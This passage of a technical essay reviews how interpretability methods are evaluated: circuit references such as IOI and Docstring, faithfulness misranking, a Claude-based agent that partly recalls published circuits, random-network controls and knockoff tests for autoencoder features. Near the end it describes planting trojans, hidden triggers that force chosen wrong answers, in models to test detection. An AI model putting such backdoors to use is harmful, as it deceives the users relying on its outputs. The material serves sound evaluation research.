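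The scores don't show whether the overlap in authors mattered. ACDC's AUC was 0.98 on Docstring, 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on Greater-Than, the only one of the three that has no author in common with ACDC. But the circuits also differ in size and task, and the Docstring circuit comes from a different model.

### Settings chosen with the answer in view

Researchers often adjust a method while testing it on known circuits. For the compiled programs, Conmy and colleagues randomised the token position information in the corrupted inputs. Without this change, ACDC missed every component that depends only on position, because patching can't detect information that is the same in both inputs. The change is sensible, but the need for it is much easier to see when one knows which components are missing.

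The choice of threshold has a similar problem. In the Docstring run, ACDC selected 34 edges with the threshold at 0.095, close to the reference's 37, and 258 edges with the threshold at 0.005. Someone studying an unknown circuit would have no reference list to check which result was closer.

Conmy and colleagues recommend that ACDC preserve KL divergence, partly because this recovered several circuits that researchers had found with other measures. They also scored ACDC on those circuits, which could have inflated the results. To check, we can choose the settings on some circuits and score them on another. There were four combinations of settings, from two measures to preserve and two kinds of replacement activation. KL divergence with corrupted activations had the highest edge AUC on all three manual circuits, so choosing the settings on any two and testing on the third gives the same scores.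 But, as noted earlier, this choice doesn't carry over to the compiled programs.

Trying many settings raises the best score even if no setting is better than the others. Suppose ten settings all have a true sensitivity of 60%, and their measured values vary independently with a standard deviation of 8 points. The best of the ten will average about 72%. Choosing settings on five circuits, testing on a sixth, and repeating this for each circuit removes that bias, but not errors that the method shares with all six references.

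### An agent tested on published circuits

A language model may have read the studies that provide the reference set. Haklay and colleagues examined this risk using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. Its task was to explain what each component of a known circuit does. For each component, the agent starts with 20 prompts, the token position of interest, and some initial results. It then repeats three steps:

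1. Analyse the latest results.
2. Propose several hypotheses about the component's role.
3. Choose experiments to test them, on the original prompts or new ones.

The agent can examine attention patterns, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for possible next tokens. It used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component over 4.5 rounds. Once it had described every component, Claude grouped them by similar function without running more experiments.

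Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on the six hand-analysed tasks listed earlier. GPT-5 acted as the judge and matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. They used three measures:

- **Component functionality accuracy:** the share of components whose description the judge matches to the correct published group.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy:** the share of each agent-made group that belongs to the published group the judge matches it to, averaged over the agent's groups.
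- **Component assignment accuracy:** the share of components in matching groups, after pairing the agent's groups with the published ones to maximise the overlap. This measure doesn't use the judge.

For example, suppose one published group contains heads 1, 2 and 3 and the other contains heads 4 and 5, but the agent groups heads 1 and 2 together and heads 3, 4 and 5 together. Four of the five heads are in matching groups, so the assignment accuracy is 80%. If the judge matches both descriptions as expected, the cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 2/2 and 2/3, or 83%.

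For comparison, a one-shot system gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in a single pass. Both systems agreed with the published explanations often but not consistently, and the agent did no better overall. The agent tested its hypotheses on new prompts, which the one-shot system couldn't do, but all three measures evaluate only the final description, regardless of how good the experiments were.

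A system can also match many published descriptions without learning anything about individual components, for example by giving every component the description of the largest published group. The table shows how often that description would match.

| Task | Size of largest group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 4 of 14 | 29% |
| Coloured Objects | 11 of 27 | 41% |
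| Acronyms | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Entity Tracking | 40 of 64 | 63% |
| Greater-Than | 8 of 12 | 67% |

For Greater-Than, the type of component is enough to get 100%, since one group contains all the heads and the other all the MLPs. Token positions also reveal part of the answer, because Claude sorted the components at each position separately. The GPT-2 IOI heads act at three positions, and making one group per position would give an assignment accuracy of 10/18 (56%) without any experiments.

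### Recall of the IOI circuit

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. The answer they published names 17 different heads, 16 of which are on the 18-head list. Scored as a circuit-finding method, Claude's memory would have a sensitivity of 89% and a precision of 94%. The one head it named that isn't on the list is 1.4, and the two it missed are the negative name movers.

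GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately. Eight of the ten heads it named were on the list. If a description includes the head's number, the judge could use that number to match even a vague description to the right group.

Memorisation was hard to notice from the agent's behaviour. Claude didn't say that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original study's terms. The one-shot system did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes, even though Claude could recall most of the answer. Imperfect scores therefore don't show that a model hasn't memorised the reference.

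Claude said in every run that it didn't recognise the Entity Tracking circuit, but its guess about how the studied model does the task was broadly similar to the published explanation. The task is to say what is in a given box, so it is easy to guess that some heads find the right box and others copy its contents. Using a circuit that Claude has never seen prevents recall but not this kind of guessing.

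### Testing memory by adding noise

To find out whether the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the IOI task. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled values with the originals:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

The results are accurate at α = 0 and completely shuffled at α = 1. Both systems became much less accurate when α was above 0.7, but changed little at lower values. If Claude relied only on memory, even heavy noise should have made little difference.

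The decline at high noise shows that memory alone doesn't explain the scores. The stability at lower noise is ambiguous, because the results may still have contained enough information for the system to score well without memory. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on one name in a 14-token sentence. With α = 0.7, that name still receives 29% on average over many shuffles, while each other token receives about 5%. Even with α = 0.9, the averages are 14% and 7%. A system that had never seen the IOI circuit could therefore find the pattern by comparing several prompts.

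The decline doesn't rule out help from memory either. The agent was told to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have followed misleading results even if it knew the published answer. A more direct test would give the agent accurate results from one head, labelled with another head's number. If it described the head named in the label instead of the one that produced the results, it would be relying on memory.

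### When the published description is wrong

Scoring explanations by their agreement with a reference can also penalise a correct one. Haklay and colleagues ran the test described earlier, which cast doubt on the "previous-token" label of head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, because the agent's experiments didn't consistently show the published pattern. Under the original scoring, an agent would be marked wrong for rejecting that label and right for remembering it.

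They found a similar problem in Entity Tracking, where 40 heads are labelled "value fetcher" because they supposedly find the correct object and copy it. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in more than half of 500 examples. Head 24.5 did so in 17% of examples, and in 66% its output most strongly favoured an incorrect object from the prompt. Some of these heads may still help to fetch the object on certain prompts, but the label is doubtful for many.

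Four people who had worked on the Entity Tracking circuit also co-wrote the *Pitfalls* study. In this case, the overlap didn't stop them from criticising their own reference.

### Comparing heads by swapping their weights

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't use published descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair, they swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend and, separately, those that determine what the heads write. They measured how far each swap shifted the next-token probabilities and averaged the two distances.

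The silhouette score shows whether the heads in a group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. If a head's average distance is 0.2 to its own group and 0.5 to the nearest other group, its score is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
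|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored well above random ones, so they reflect something about how the heads behave. But none scored above 0.21, and for Coloured Objects they were no better than the one-shot system's groups. Across repeated runs, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more closely with the published ones, except for IOI in Pythia-160M, where there was almost no correlation.

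This test doesn't rely on the researchers' descriptions, but Claude's memory can still affect the result. If Claude reproduced the published IOI groups from memory, it would get their score of 0.21, far above its average. The test also can't detect a wrong description, since two heads can be interchangeable even if nobody has understood what they do. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that addresses only some of the problems they found.

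### Successes without a denominator

Selective reporting can make a method appear to agree with known mechanisms much more often than it does. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers on machine learning in genomics and related fields from 2010 to 2025. Of these, 86% used only one interpretability method, and nearly half judged its results by visual inspection. Most showed one to three successful examples and typically didn't report whether the method had failed on others. Only 2.8% tested an explanation with a laboratory experiment.

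Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, extracted these details from the papers. One of the three researchers checked its output for 100 papers and agreed with 98% of it. The papers are mostly about which genes or which parts of a biological sequence affect a prediction, so the percentages may not apply to circuit studies.

Zhou and colleagues also ran five interpretability methods on three genomic models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, and compared the results with known binding sites. On one of the models, all five methods did reasonably well for the protein CTCF, but the parts of the sequence they highlighted for SP1 and TBP rarely overlapped with the known sites. A researcher could still have found a few good examples to publish. If a method succeeds on 10% of sequences, a search through 50 of them has an 89% chance of finding at least three successes.

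Circuit studies may have a similar bias. If researchers are less likely to publish a method that fails to recover the IOI circuit, published methods will seem better at recovering it than methods in general. An evaluator can avoid adding to this bias by listing the circuits in advance and reporting the result for each, including failures and runs that found nothing.

### Withheld references and blind scoring

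The most direct protection against tuning and recall is to withhold some reference circuits until the method and its settings are final. For a language-model agent, the circuits must also be absent from the model's training data. Khan and colleagues left IOI out of AgenticInterpBench for this reason. Models built for the test help because an evaluator can easily make new ones. Finding a circuit to withhold in an ordinary model takes a lot of work, and the circuit stops being secret once someone publishes it.

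Since a model can guess the role of a component in an unpublished circuit, the evaluator should also ask it to describe each component without experimental results. Suppose it gets 60% right this way and 70% right with experiments. The 70% is the accuracy of its descriptions, but only the 10-point difference is evidence that the experiments helped.

Blind scoring prevents the person or model judging a claim from knowing where it came from. The evaluator can remove head numbers and system names, then mix the method's descriptions with the published ones and some that are deliberately wrong. Whoever reviews doubtful entries in the reference shouldn't know whether the method flagged them. In the Docstring case, this would mean reviewing all the listed heads and a sample of the unlisted ones without seeing ACDC's output. Blinding can't correct a mistake in the reference that the judge would also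 make, and a judge may recognise a famous circuit even without the head numbers.

Zhou and colleagues recommend setting numerical criteria before looking at any explanations. For laboratory tests, they recommend selecting cases at random across the full range of scores and registering them in advance. The same rules would prevent someone evaluating circuits from choosing thresholds or cases after seeing which ones make the method look good.

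### Outside compilers and second techniques

An evaluator can ask someone with no stake in the method to compile the reference. This outsider may not know which connections the original researchers meant, but could ask them, as long as those researchers haven't seen the method's output. Two outsiders could also compile lists separately, and the differences would show how much the encoding depends on judgement. But if both rely on the same published experiments, they will copy the same errors.

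To find those errors, the evaluator needs a second technique that is likely to make different mistakes. For example, if patching identifies an attention head as a name mover, the evaluator could calculate from the head's weights whether it copies names. A second technique of the same type is less useful. Zhou and colleagues compared five methods for ranking DNA positions by importance. The two methods whose rankings agreed most (a correlation of 0.37) both alter the input. The two whose lists of the 20 most important positions overlapped most (a Jaccard overlap of 0.49) both work backwards from the prediction through the network. Each pair may have agreed most because its methods are similar, not because they are more accurate.

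In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod comparison to detect this problem. To apply it to circuits, an evaluator chooses at least two techniques and two tasks, runs every technique on every task, and compares the resulting circuits. The table gives two hypothetical sets of Jaccard overlaps.

| Comparison | Results follow the task | Results follow the technique |
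|---|---|---|
| Same task, different techniques | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Different tasks, same technique | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Different tasks, different techniques | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first set, two techniques find similar circuits for the same task, and each finds different circuits for different tasks. In the second, each technique finds mostly the same parts for every task, so its agreement with a reference made by a similar technique would mean little.

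The comparison is harder to interpret when circuits really share parts. Four of the eight heads in the Acronyms circuit are also among the 18 IOI heads, while eight heads chosen at random would include only one of those 18 on average. Researchers found both circuits with similar techniques, which could explain some of the overlap. But the shared heads also seem to do similar things in both tasks. Head 9.9 copies names in IOI and letters in Acronyms, so at least part of the overlap is probably real. Two different techniques can also agree on every task while both missing the same parts, such as backup heads.

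## Estimating false positives among unlisted claims

A claim that isn't in the reference set may be a mistake or a new discovery. An evaluator can find out through adjudication, which means testing the claim with a fresh experiment. If testing every unlisted claim would take too long, the evaluator can test a random sample to estimate how many are false. The evaluator can also run the method on a negative control, such as a network with random weights, in which the claimed mechanism can't exist, so anything the method finds there is false.

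### Testing a sample of unlisted claims

In the version of the 1,000-edge example where researchers had listed the easy edges, the method flagged 90 edges, 57 of which were on the list. If all 33 unlisted edges were false, the false-discovery proportion would be 37%. Suppose the evaluator tests a random sample of 15 of the 33 by patching, and 10 pass.

1. Five of the 15 fail, so about a third of the unlisted claims are false.
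2. A third of 33 is 11 false claims.
3. Dividing 11 by all 90 claims gives a false-discovery proportion of 12%.

In this example the method actually made 10 false claims, or 11%. The evaluator wouldn't know that, and 15 tests leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 5 of 15 runs from 12% to 62%, and multiplying both ends by 33/90 gives a range of roughly 4% to 23%. This range is slightly too wide, because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of unlisted claims, while the evaluator has tested 15 of only 33. An exact calculation that accounts for this gives between 6 and 18 false claims, or 7% to 20%.

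The sample has to be random. If researchers test only the 15 claims with the highest scores, nearly all might pass while most of the other 18 are false. To examine strong and weak claims separately, an evaluator can sample randomly from each group and weight each group's failure rate by its size. Suppose 18 unlisted claims have high scores and 15 have low ones. If 1 of 8 tested high-scoring claims and 4 of 7 tested low-scoring claims fail, the estimate is 18 × 1/8 + 15 × 4/7, or about 11 false claims.

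The calculation also assumes that all 57 listed claims are true. If the list may contain mistakes that the method shares, the evaluator should test some of the listed claims too. This can take many tests. If the evaluator tests 15 of the 57 listed claims and all 15 pass, the one-sided 95% upper limit is still eight false claims among the 57.

Finally, the test has to be accurate and capable of giving a different result from the method. If ACDC flagged an edge because patching it changed the output, patching it again on the same prompts will give the same result. New prompts can reveal flukes, but only a second technique, as recommended earlier, can reveal systematic errors in patching.

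The formula that corrects for a judge's errors also works for a test's errors. The table shows different estimates from the same result, 10 passes out of 15.

| Real claims that pass the test | False claims that pass | Estimated false claims | Share of all 90 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 11 | 12% |
| 95% | 30% | 14 | 16% |
| 75% | 5% | 4 | 4% |

The last row could describe a strict patching test that misses backup components. Most edges that fail it would be real, so the uncorrected estimate is much too high.

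To measure how often false claims pass, the evaluator can mix in some edges that are neither on the list nor flagged by the method. The example has 907 such edges, and only 17 are real. But edges the method wrongly flagged are probably harder to reject than edges chosen at random, so this check may underestimate how often false claims pass. To measure how often real claims pass, the evaluator can use listed edges, though these may be easier to confirm than unlisted ones.

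### How replacement activations affect the test

An evaluator can patch a single edge in the full model to see whether the output depends on it. This leaves the rest of the model intact, but a backup route can hide the effect. Alternatively, the evaluator can add the edge to a circuit, or swap it for another edge, and see whether the circuit becomes more faithful. That requires replacing all the activations outside the circuit, and the result can depend on the replacement values the evaluator chooses.

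Suppose head H adds 3 to the logit of the right name when a component outside the circuit supplies a signal of 1, and adds nothing without that signal. The component supplies the signal on every prompt. Another head, K, always adds 1.

| Replacement for the outside signal | Circuit containing H | Circuit containing K |
|---|---|---|
| Its value on another prompt, or its average | 3 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 |

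With zeros, K's circuit looks better, although H contributes more in the full model. Someone could reply that the supporting component belongs in the circuit, and that a circuit without it deserves a low score. That depends on what "part of the mechanism" means, so the evaluator should define the phrase before running any tests.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in 2024 that the choice of replacement changes faithfulness scores. Conmy and colleagues explain that one argument for using activations from other prompts is that zeros and averages can push the model into states it would never reach in normal use. They preferred activations from other prompts for a different reason, which was that more interpretability projects had used them.

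### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits of the same size, on four hand-analysed tasks and on ten built models. They made the alternative circuits by swapping parts of each reference circuit for parts outside it. They swapped anywhere from a single part to 75% of the circuit, and made 30 random versions at each level where possible.

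They gave every circuit two scores, F and Q. Faithfulness, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, measured on 100 prompts. Q, the standard for judging F, is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, even when the full model is wrong. For Greater-Than, Q is the share of the circuit's answers that are correct. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the lower Q had the higher F.

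For F, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, averages, or zeros. For Q, they always used activations from other prompts. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the altered circuits for the hand-analysed tasks. The average difference in Q between the two circuits of a misranked pair is in parentheses.

| Task | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
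|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, faithfulness with zeros did slightly worse than chance. The problem also occurs when the mechanism is known. In one built model, faithfulness with zeros misranked 72% of the pairs that compared the true circuit with an altered one, and the average loss in those pairs was 61 points.

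Only the "other prompts" column uses the same kind of replacement for both scores, so part of the disagreement in the other two columns comes from using different replacements. If zeros were the right choice and other prompts the wrong one, the same figures would be evidence against using other prompts. The figures show that the choice of replacement matters a great deal, but not which choice is correct.

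The errors in the "other prompts" column are mostly small. Across the four tasks, the median loss was 1 point, and only 12% of the misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. On IOI, each Q is based on 300 answers (100 prompts, each run with three sets of replacements), so a 1-point difference is three answers and could easily be chance. F and Q also measure different things, since a circuit's probabilities can move closer to the full model's while its top answer changes. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that some of the losses are too large to dismiss.

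Adjudication usually involves small changes, so comparisons in which only one part differs are the most relevant. On the hand-analysed tasks, F with activations from other prompts misranked 24 of the 120 pairs of a reference circuit and a version with one part swapped. Each of these mistakes lost less than 5 points of Q. Swapping one of the 963 edges in the IOI circuit hardly changed its behaviour, with an average Q of 98.96% compared with 99.00% for the reference. An evaluator can't learn much about a single edge from such a small difference.

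### Misranking among discovered circuits

The alternatives in that experiment were random, so Geng and colleagues repeated it with circuits that discovery methods had found. They ran four methods 30 times on each task, with different prompts each time, and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that selects edges. These are the shares of misranked pairs on the hand-analysed tasks.

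| Method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

These rates are higher than those for the random alternatives, probably because circuits from the same method tend to be similarly good and therefore hard to rank. With activations from other prompts, the average loss was between 0.9 and 2.0 points. Using a different faithfulness score made little difference. KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, compared with 16.4% for the difference in logits and 17.6% for the difference in probabilities.

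### Restoring the missing context

Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacements were causing the errors, by changing the inputs of components inside the circuit. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the circuits differed by at least 0.5 points of Q and the error occurred on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they did the following:

1. Group the connections outside the circuit by the component that receives them.
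2. Choose some of these groups at random, and give their connections the values they have in the full model on the same prompt. Leave the other replacements unchanged.
3. Check whether the better circuit now has the higher faithfulness score.
4. If it does, repeat the check on the other set of prompts.

They restored ten random selections of groups at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring 5% of the groups was enough in 60 pairs, which typically meant restoring the inputs to one component.

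The restorations also corrected 49 of the 50 errors that occurred with activations from other prompts. An activation that is normal on the prompt it came from can still disrupt a circuit on a different prompt.

This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the errors, but weaker evidence that they are the only cause, because each pair had up to 50 chances and needed only one success. It would help to compare this result with how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The restored values may also contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues use restoration to diagnose the problem, not as a better faithfulness score.

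Q also has limits, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model without being the mechanism the model uses. On all ten built models, the circuits that EAP-IG found had an average Q at least as high as the true circuit's. Most of these circuits differed from one another, so nearly all of them must have differed from the true one. The Docstring reference had a Q of only 34%, which fits the earlier evidence that its list of edges is incomplete. The study therefore shows that a circuit can score higher on faithfulness while behaving less like the model, but it doesn't establish that the higher-scoring circuit has fewer real parts.

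The safest way to adjudicate the sampled claims is to test each one with more than one kind of replacement and report those whose result depends on the replacement used. Suppose 8 of the 15 claims pass every version of the test, 3 fail every version, and 4 give mixed results. Then between 3 and 7 of the 15 are false, which implies 7 to 15 false claims among the 33 unlisted ones, or 7% to 17% of all 90, before allowing for sampling error. The weight-swapping test described earlier could serve as an additional check on claims about what attention heads do.

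### Dead salmons

While adjudication tests individual claims, a negative control tests the whole method by showing how much it finds when there is nothing to find. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared related to the task. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

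*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model. It set all the weights to random values, ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. Each was weak, and correcting for the number of tests would probably remove them.

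A correction doesn't help when a random network really does contain the information. Random layers scramble the input but don't erase it, so a classifier trained on their activations may still detect the word "terrible" in a sentence with accuracy well above chance. That accuracy doesn't show what the model learned during training. A fair test compares the classifier's accuracy on the trained network with the accuracy of the same classifier trained on random versions of the network.

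*Dead Salmons* turns this comparison into a hypothesis test. The evaluator applies the method to the trained model and records a score T, such as the accuracy of a classifier or the faithfulness of a circuit. The evaluator then applies the same method to B randomised models. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 randomised models score as high as the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised models, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough for a test at the usual 0.05 threshold.

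The study applied the test with 100 randomised models in three experiments:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Classifiers trained on every layer did much better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. None did significantly better than classifiers trained on random versions of BERT, although the later layers came closer to a difference.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves.
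- **Locations in Pythia-160M.** The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. After passing through layers with random weights, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clearly significant.

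In the third experiment, the random versions kept the trained embeddings. This made the control stricter, because the random layers received everything the model had learned about individual tokens. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that the later layers add something to what the embeddings contain.

### What each control rules out

*Dead Salmons* lists several ways to make a control, each of which tests a different explanation for a finding. If the finding is clearly stronger in the trained model than in the control, the evaluator can rule out the explanation given for that control in the second column.

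| Control | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The method fitted random noise in the labels | Whether the information was already in the input |
| All weights random | The input and architecture alone produce the finding | Whether the model uses what it learned |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The finding comes from the embeddings | Whether the trained layers use it for the behaviour in question |
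| Randomly rotated activations | Any set of directions would have worked as well | Whether these directions affect the output |
| Partly trained model | The finding was already there at that stage of training | Whether it causes any behaviour learned later |

Some controls are cheap. An evaluator can rotate stored activations or shuffle labels without training another model.

Controls can also give a rough estimate of the false-discovery proportion. Suppose the method flags 90 edges in the trained model and an average of 12 in randomised versions with the same 1,000 edges. If it wrongly flags the same share of the 900 edges outside the trained model's mechanism, about 11 of its 90 claims are false, or 12%. This agrees with the adjudication estimate only because the numbers were chosen that way. Activations in trained models have patterns that those in randomised models lack, and these patterns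 could cause many more false claims than estimated, or fewer.

Circuits need a different kind of comparison, because the method may return a circuit for any network. Conmy and colleagues included experiments on networks with reset weights in their study of ACDC. Such a network can't do the IOI task, but it still produces some output for every prompt. ACDC normally looks for edges that preserve the network's output, whether or not that output is correct, so it can return a circuit for a reset network too. The evaluator should therefore compare the circuits' sizes and how well they do the task. If ACDC needs 1,000 edges to preserve the predictions of each network, the small size of the trained model's circuit isn't evidence of a mechanism.

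A reset network also can't reveal every kind of false claim. Some parts of a trained model matter for almost any task, such as the MLPs that kept appearing in circuits for unrelated tasks. A method that mistakes these parts for ones specific to one task would pass this control, because a reset network has no such parts. Comparing against an unrelated task, as described earlier, can reveal the mistake.

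Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. According to *Dead Salmons*, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers also produced features that seemed interpretable. The autoencoder isn't necessarily at fault, because information about individual words can survive random layers. A feature could respond reliably to one word, and it could be accurate to describe it as detecting that word. But the result means that an accurate description is no evidence that the model learned the feature. Researchers who claim it did should show that features in the trained model do better than those in a random one, for example at representing concepts that don't depend on a single word.

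Even tests based on interventions can succeed on random networks. The interchange test mentioned earlier counts how often a network's output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. It needs an alignment map to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that this approach can find an algorithm in an untrained network, because a flexible enough map can do much of the computation itself.

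Fitting the same map to an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the map. If the trained network scores 95% and the untrained one 90%, the 95% is weak evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm. Using only simple maps reduces this problem, but a failure could then mean that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it stores the variables in a more complicated way.

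*Dead Salmons* calls passing these controls "a low bar". A control can show that a finding is unlikely to come from a random network, but other explanations may pass just as easily. For example, Chen and colleagues found two nearly separate IOI circuits in GPT-2 that both gave the right name every time. Both would probably beat a random network by a wide margin, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

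### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

Controls based on whole networks don't show which individual findings are false. Knockoffs address this by giving every feature its own control. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to look for sentiment-related features in Pythia-70M. The study ran the model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and kept the 512 of the sparse autoencoder's 32,768 columns with the highest average activation. The procedure then has four steps.

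The procedure makes a fake copy of every feature, called a knockoff. Knockoffs should be correlated with each other and with the other features in the same way as the originals. If X₁ has a correlation of 0.4 with X₂, its knockoff should as well. More precisely, swapping any features with their knockoffs should leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged. The procedure generates the knockoffs without using the labels, so they add no information about sentiment beyond what the original features provide. Enkhbayar made them by mixing the original activations with Gaussian noise.

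The originals and copies compete in one logistic regression that predicts each sentence's label from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients toward zero.

**Calculate a statistic for every feature.** If βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and β̃ⱼ is that of its knockoff, then

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.

A large positive W means the original was much more useful than its copy. If a feature has no real connection with sentiment, its copy is as likely as the original to be more useful in the regression, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative.

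**Choose the threshold.** Because of this symmetry, the number of features with W at or below −t is an estimate of how many false ones have W at or above t. The threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the highest acceptable false-discovery rate. If 40 features have a W of at least 0.2 and three have a W of −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 4/40, so a threshold of 0.2 is just acceptable for q = 10%.

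Enkhbayar set q to 10% and obtained a threshold of 0.158, which 129 of the 512 features met. The ratio is below 10% only if at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

He writes that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 claims are false. But the guarantee is only that the share of false claims would average no more than 10% over many repetitions, so it could be higher in any one analysis.

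The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to imitate the features accurately, which they probably don't here. An autoencoder's activations are usually zero, but the knockoffs are drawn from a normal distribution, so their values almost never are. For example, the feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5% of the sentences, but its knockoff would have been non-zero on practically all of them. The regression might then give the original more weight because of how its values are distributed rather than any connection with sentiment. According to the study's abstract, the guarantee depends on a normal approximation, although the introduction states that the method doesn't assume normality.

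This procedure also defines "false" narrowly, to mean that a feature has no real association with the sentiment labels. It may still be a good feature of the model. For example, a column that detects place names would be false here but true in a study of geography. The regression also fits all the features together, so if two columns carry the same information, it may attribute the association to only one of them.

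The other 383 features are not known to be false either. The procedure limits false discoveries but not omissions, so a feature with a weak connection to sentiment may have missed the threshold. Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features carry no relevant signal is therefore stronger than the test supports.

A selected feature may also have no effect on what the model does. The labels come from people who read the reviews, and the procedure never intervenes on the model. Enkhbayar accepts that an association with the labels doesn't establish a causal role, and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. For example, an evaluator could patch each feature in a random sample of the 129 and check whether the model's predictions change.

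A random network would be a useful control here too. Knockoffs guard against chance associations, but the association between a review's words and its sentiment is real. The BERT experiment suggests that much of this information remains in random layers. An evaluator could randomise Pythia-70M's layers, train a new autoencoder on the result, and repeat the procedure. If the procedure again selected about 129 features, the original selection would be evidence that words predict sentiment, but not that the model had learned to represent sentiment.

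## Estimating what the reference set cannot show was missed

High sensitivity on listed mechanisms is little evidence of high sensitivity on unlisted ones. Suppose a model has 100 mechanisms, researchers have listed six of them, and a method finds all six. Its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 6%, if it finds only those six, to 100%. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to assume that the unlisted mechanisms resemble the listed ones, which is doubtful because researchers tend to list the ones that are easiest to find first.

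Adjudicating the method's claims can't reveal real parts that the method never flagged. The evaluator could test a random sample of unflagged parts, but few of those are real. In the 1,000-edge example, 907 edges were neither listed nor flagged, and 17 of them were real. A random sample of 100 of these edges would contain about two real ones on average, and none 13% of the time.

An evaluator can estimate what is missing in less direct ways. They can plant something in a model and see whether investigators find it, compare the results of independent searches, or remove the claimed circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives.

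### Planting a known behaviour

Planting means training a model to do something that the evaluator has chosen. A study of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose the behaviours before choosing the methods to test.
2. Train each behaviour into a separate copy of a model, and keep some copies with nothing planted.
3. Check that each behaviour appears when it should and not otherwise.
4. Give the models to investigators who don't know what was planted, or whether anything was.
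5. Count how many planted behaviours they find, and how many they report in the unplanted copies.

InterpBench and Tracr apply this idea to circuits. Even on InterpBench's tiny circuits, EAP-IG missed half of the true edges. Most studies of larger models plant a behaviour without choosing the components that produce it. Their detection rates therefore apply to claims about what a model does, since an investigator can succeed without finding any part of the mechanism.

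In an early example, Casper, Li and colleagues (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a planted bug that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. One trojan made the classifier label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. They then ran nine methods that generate images meant to reveal what triggers a given output. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

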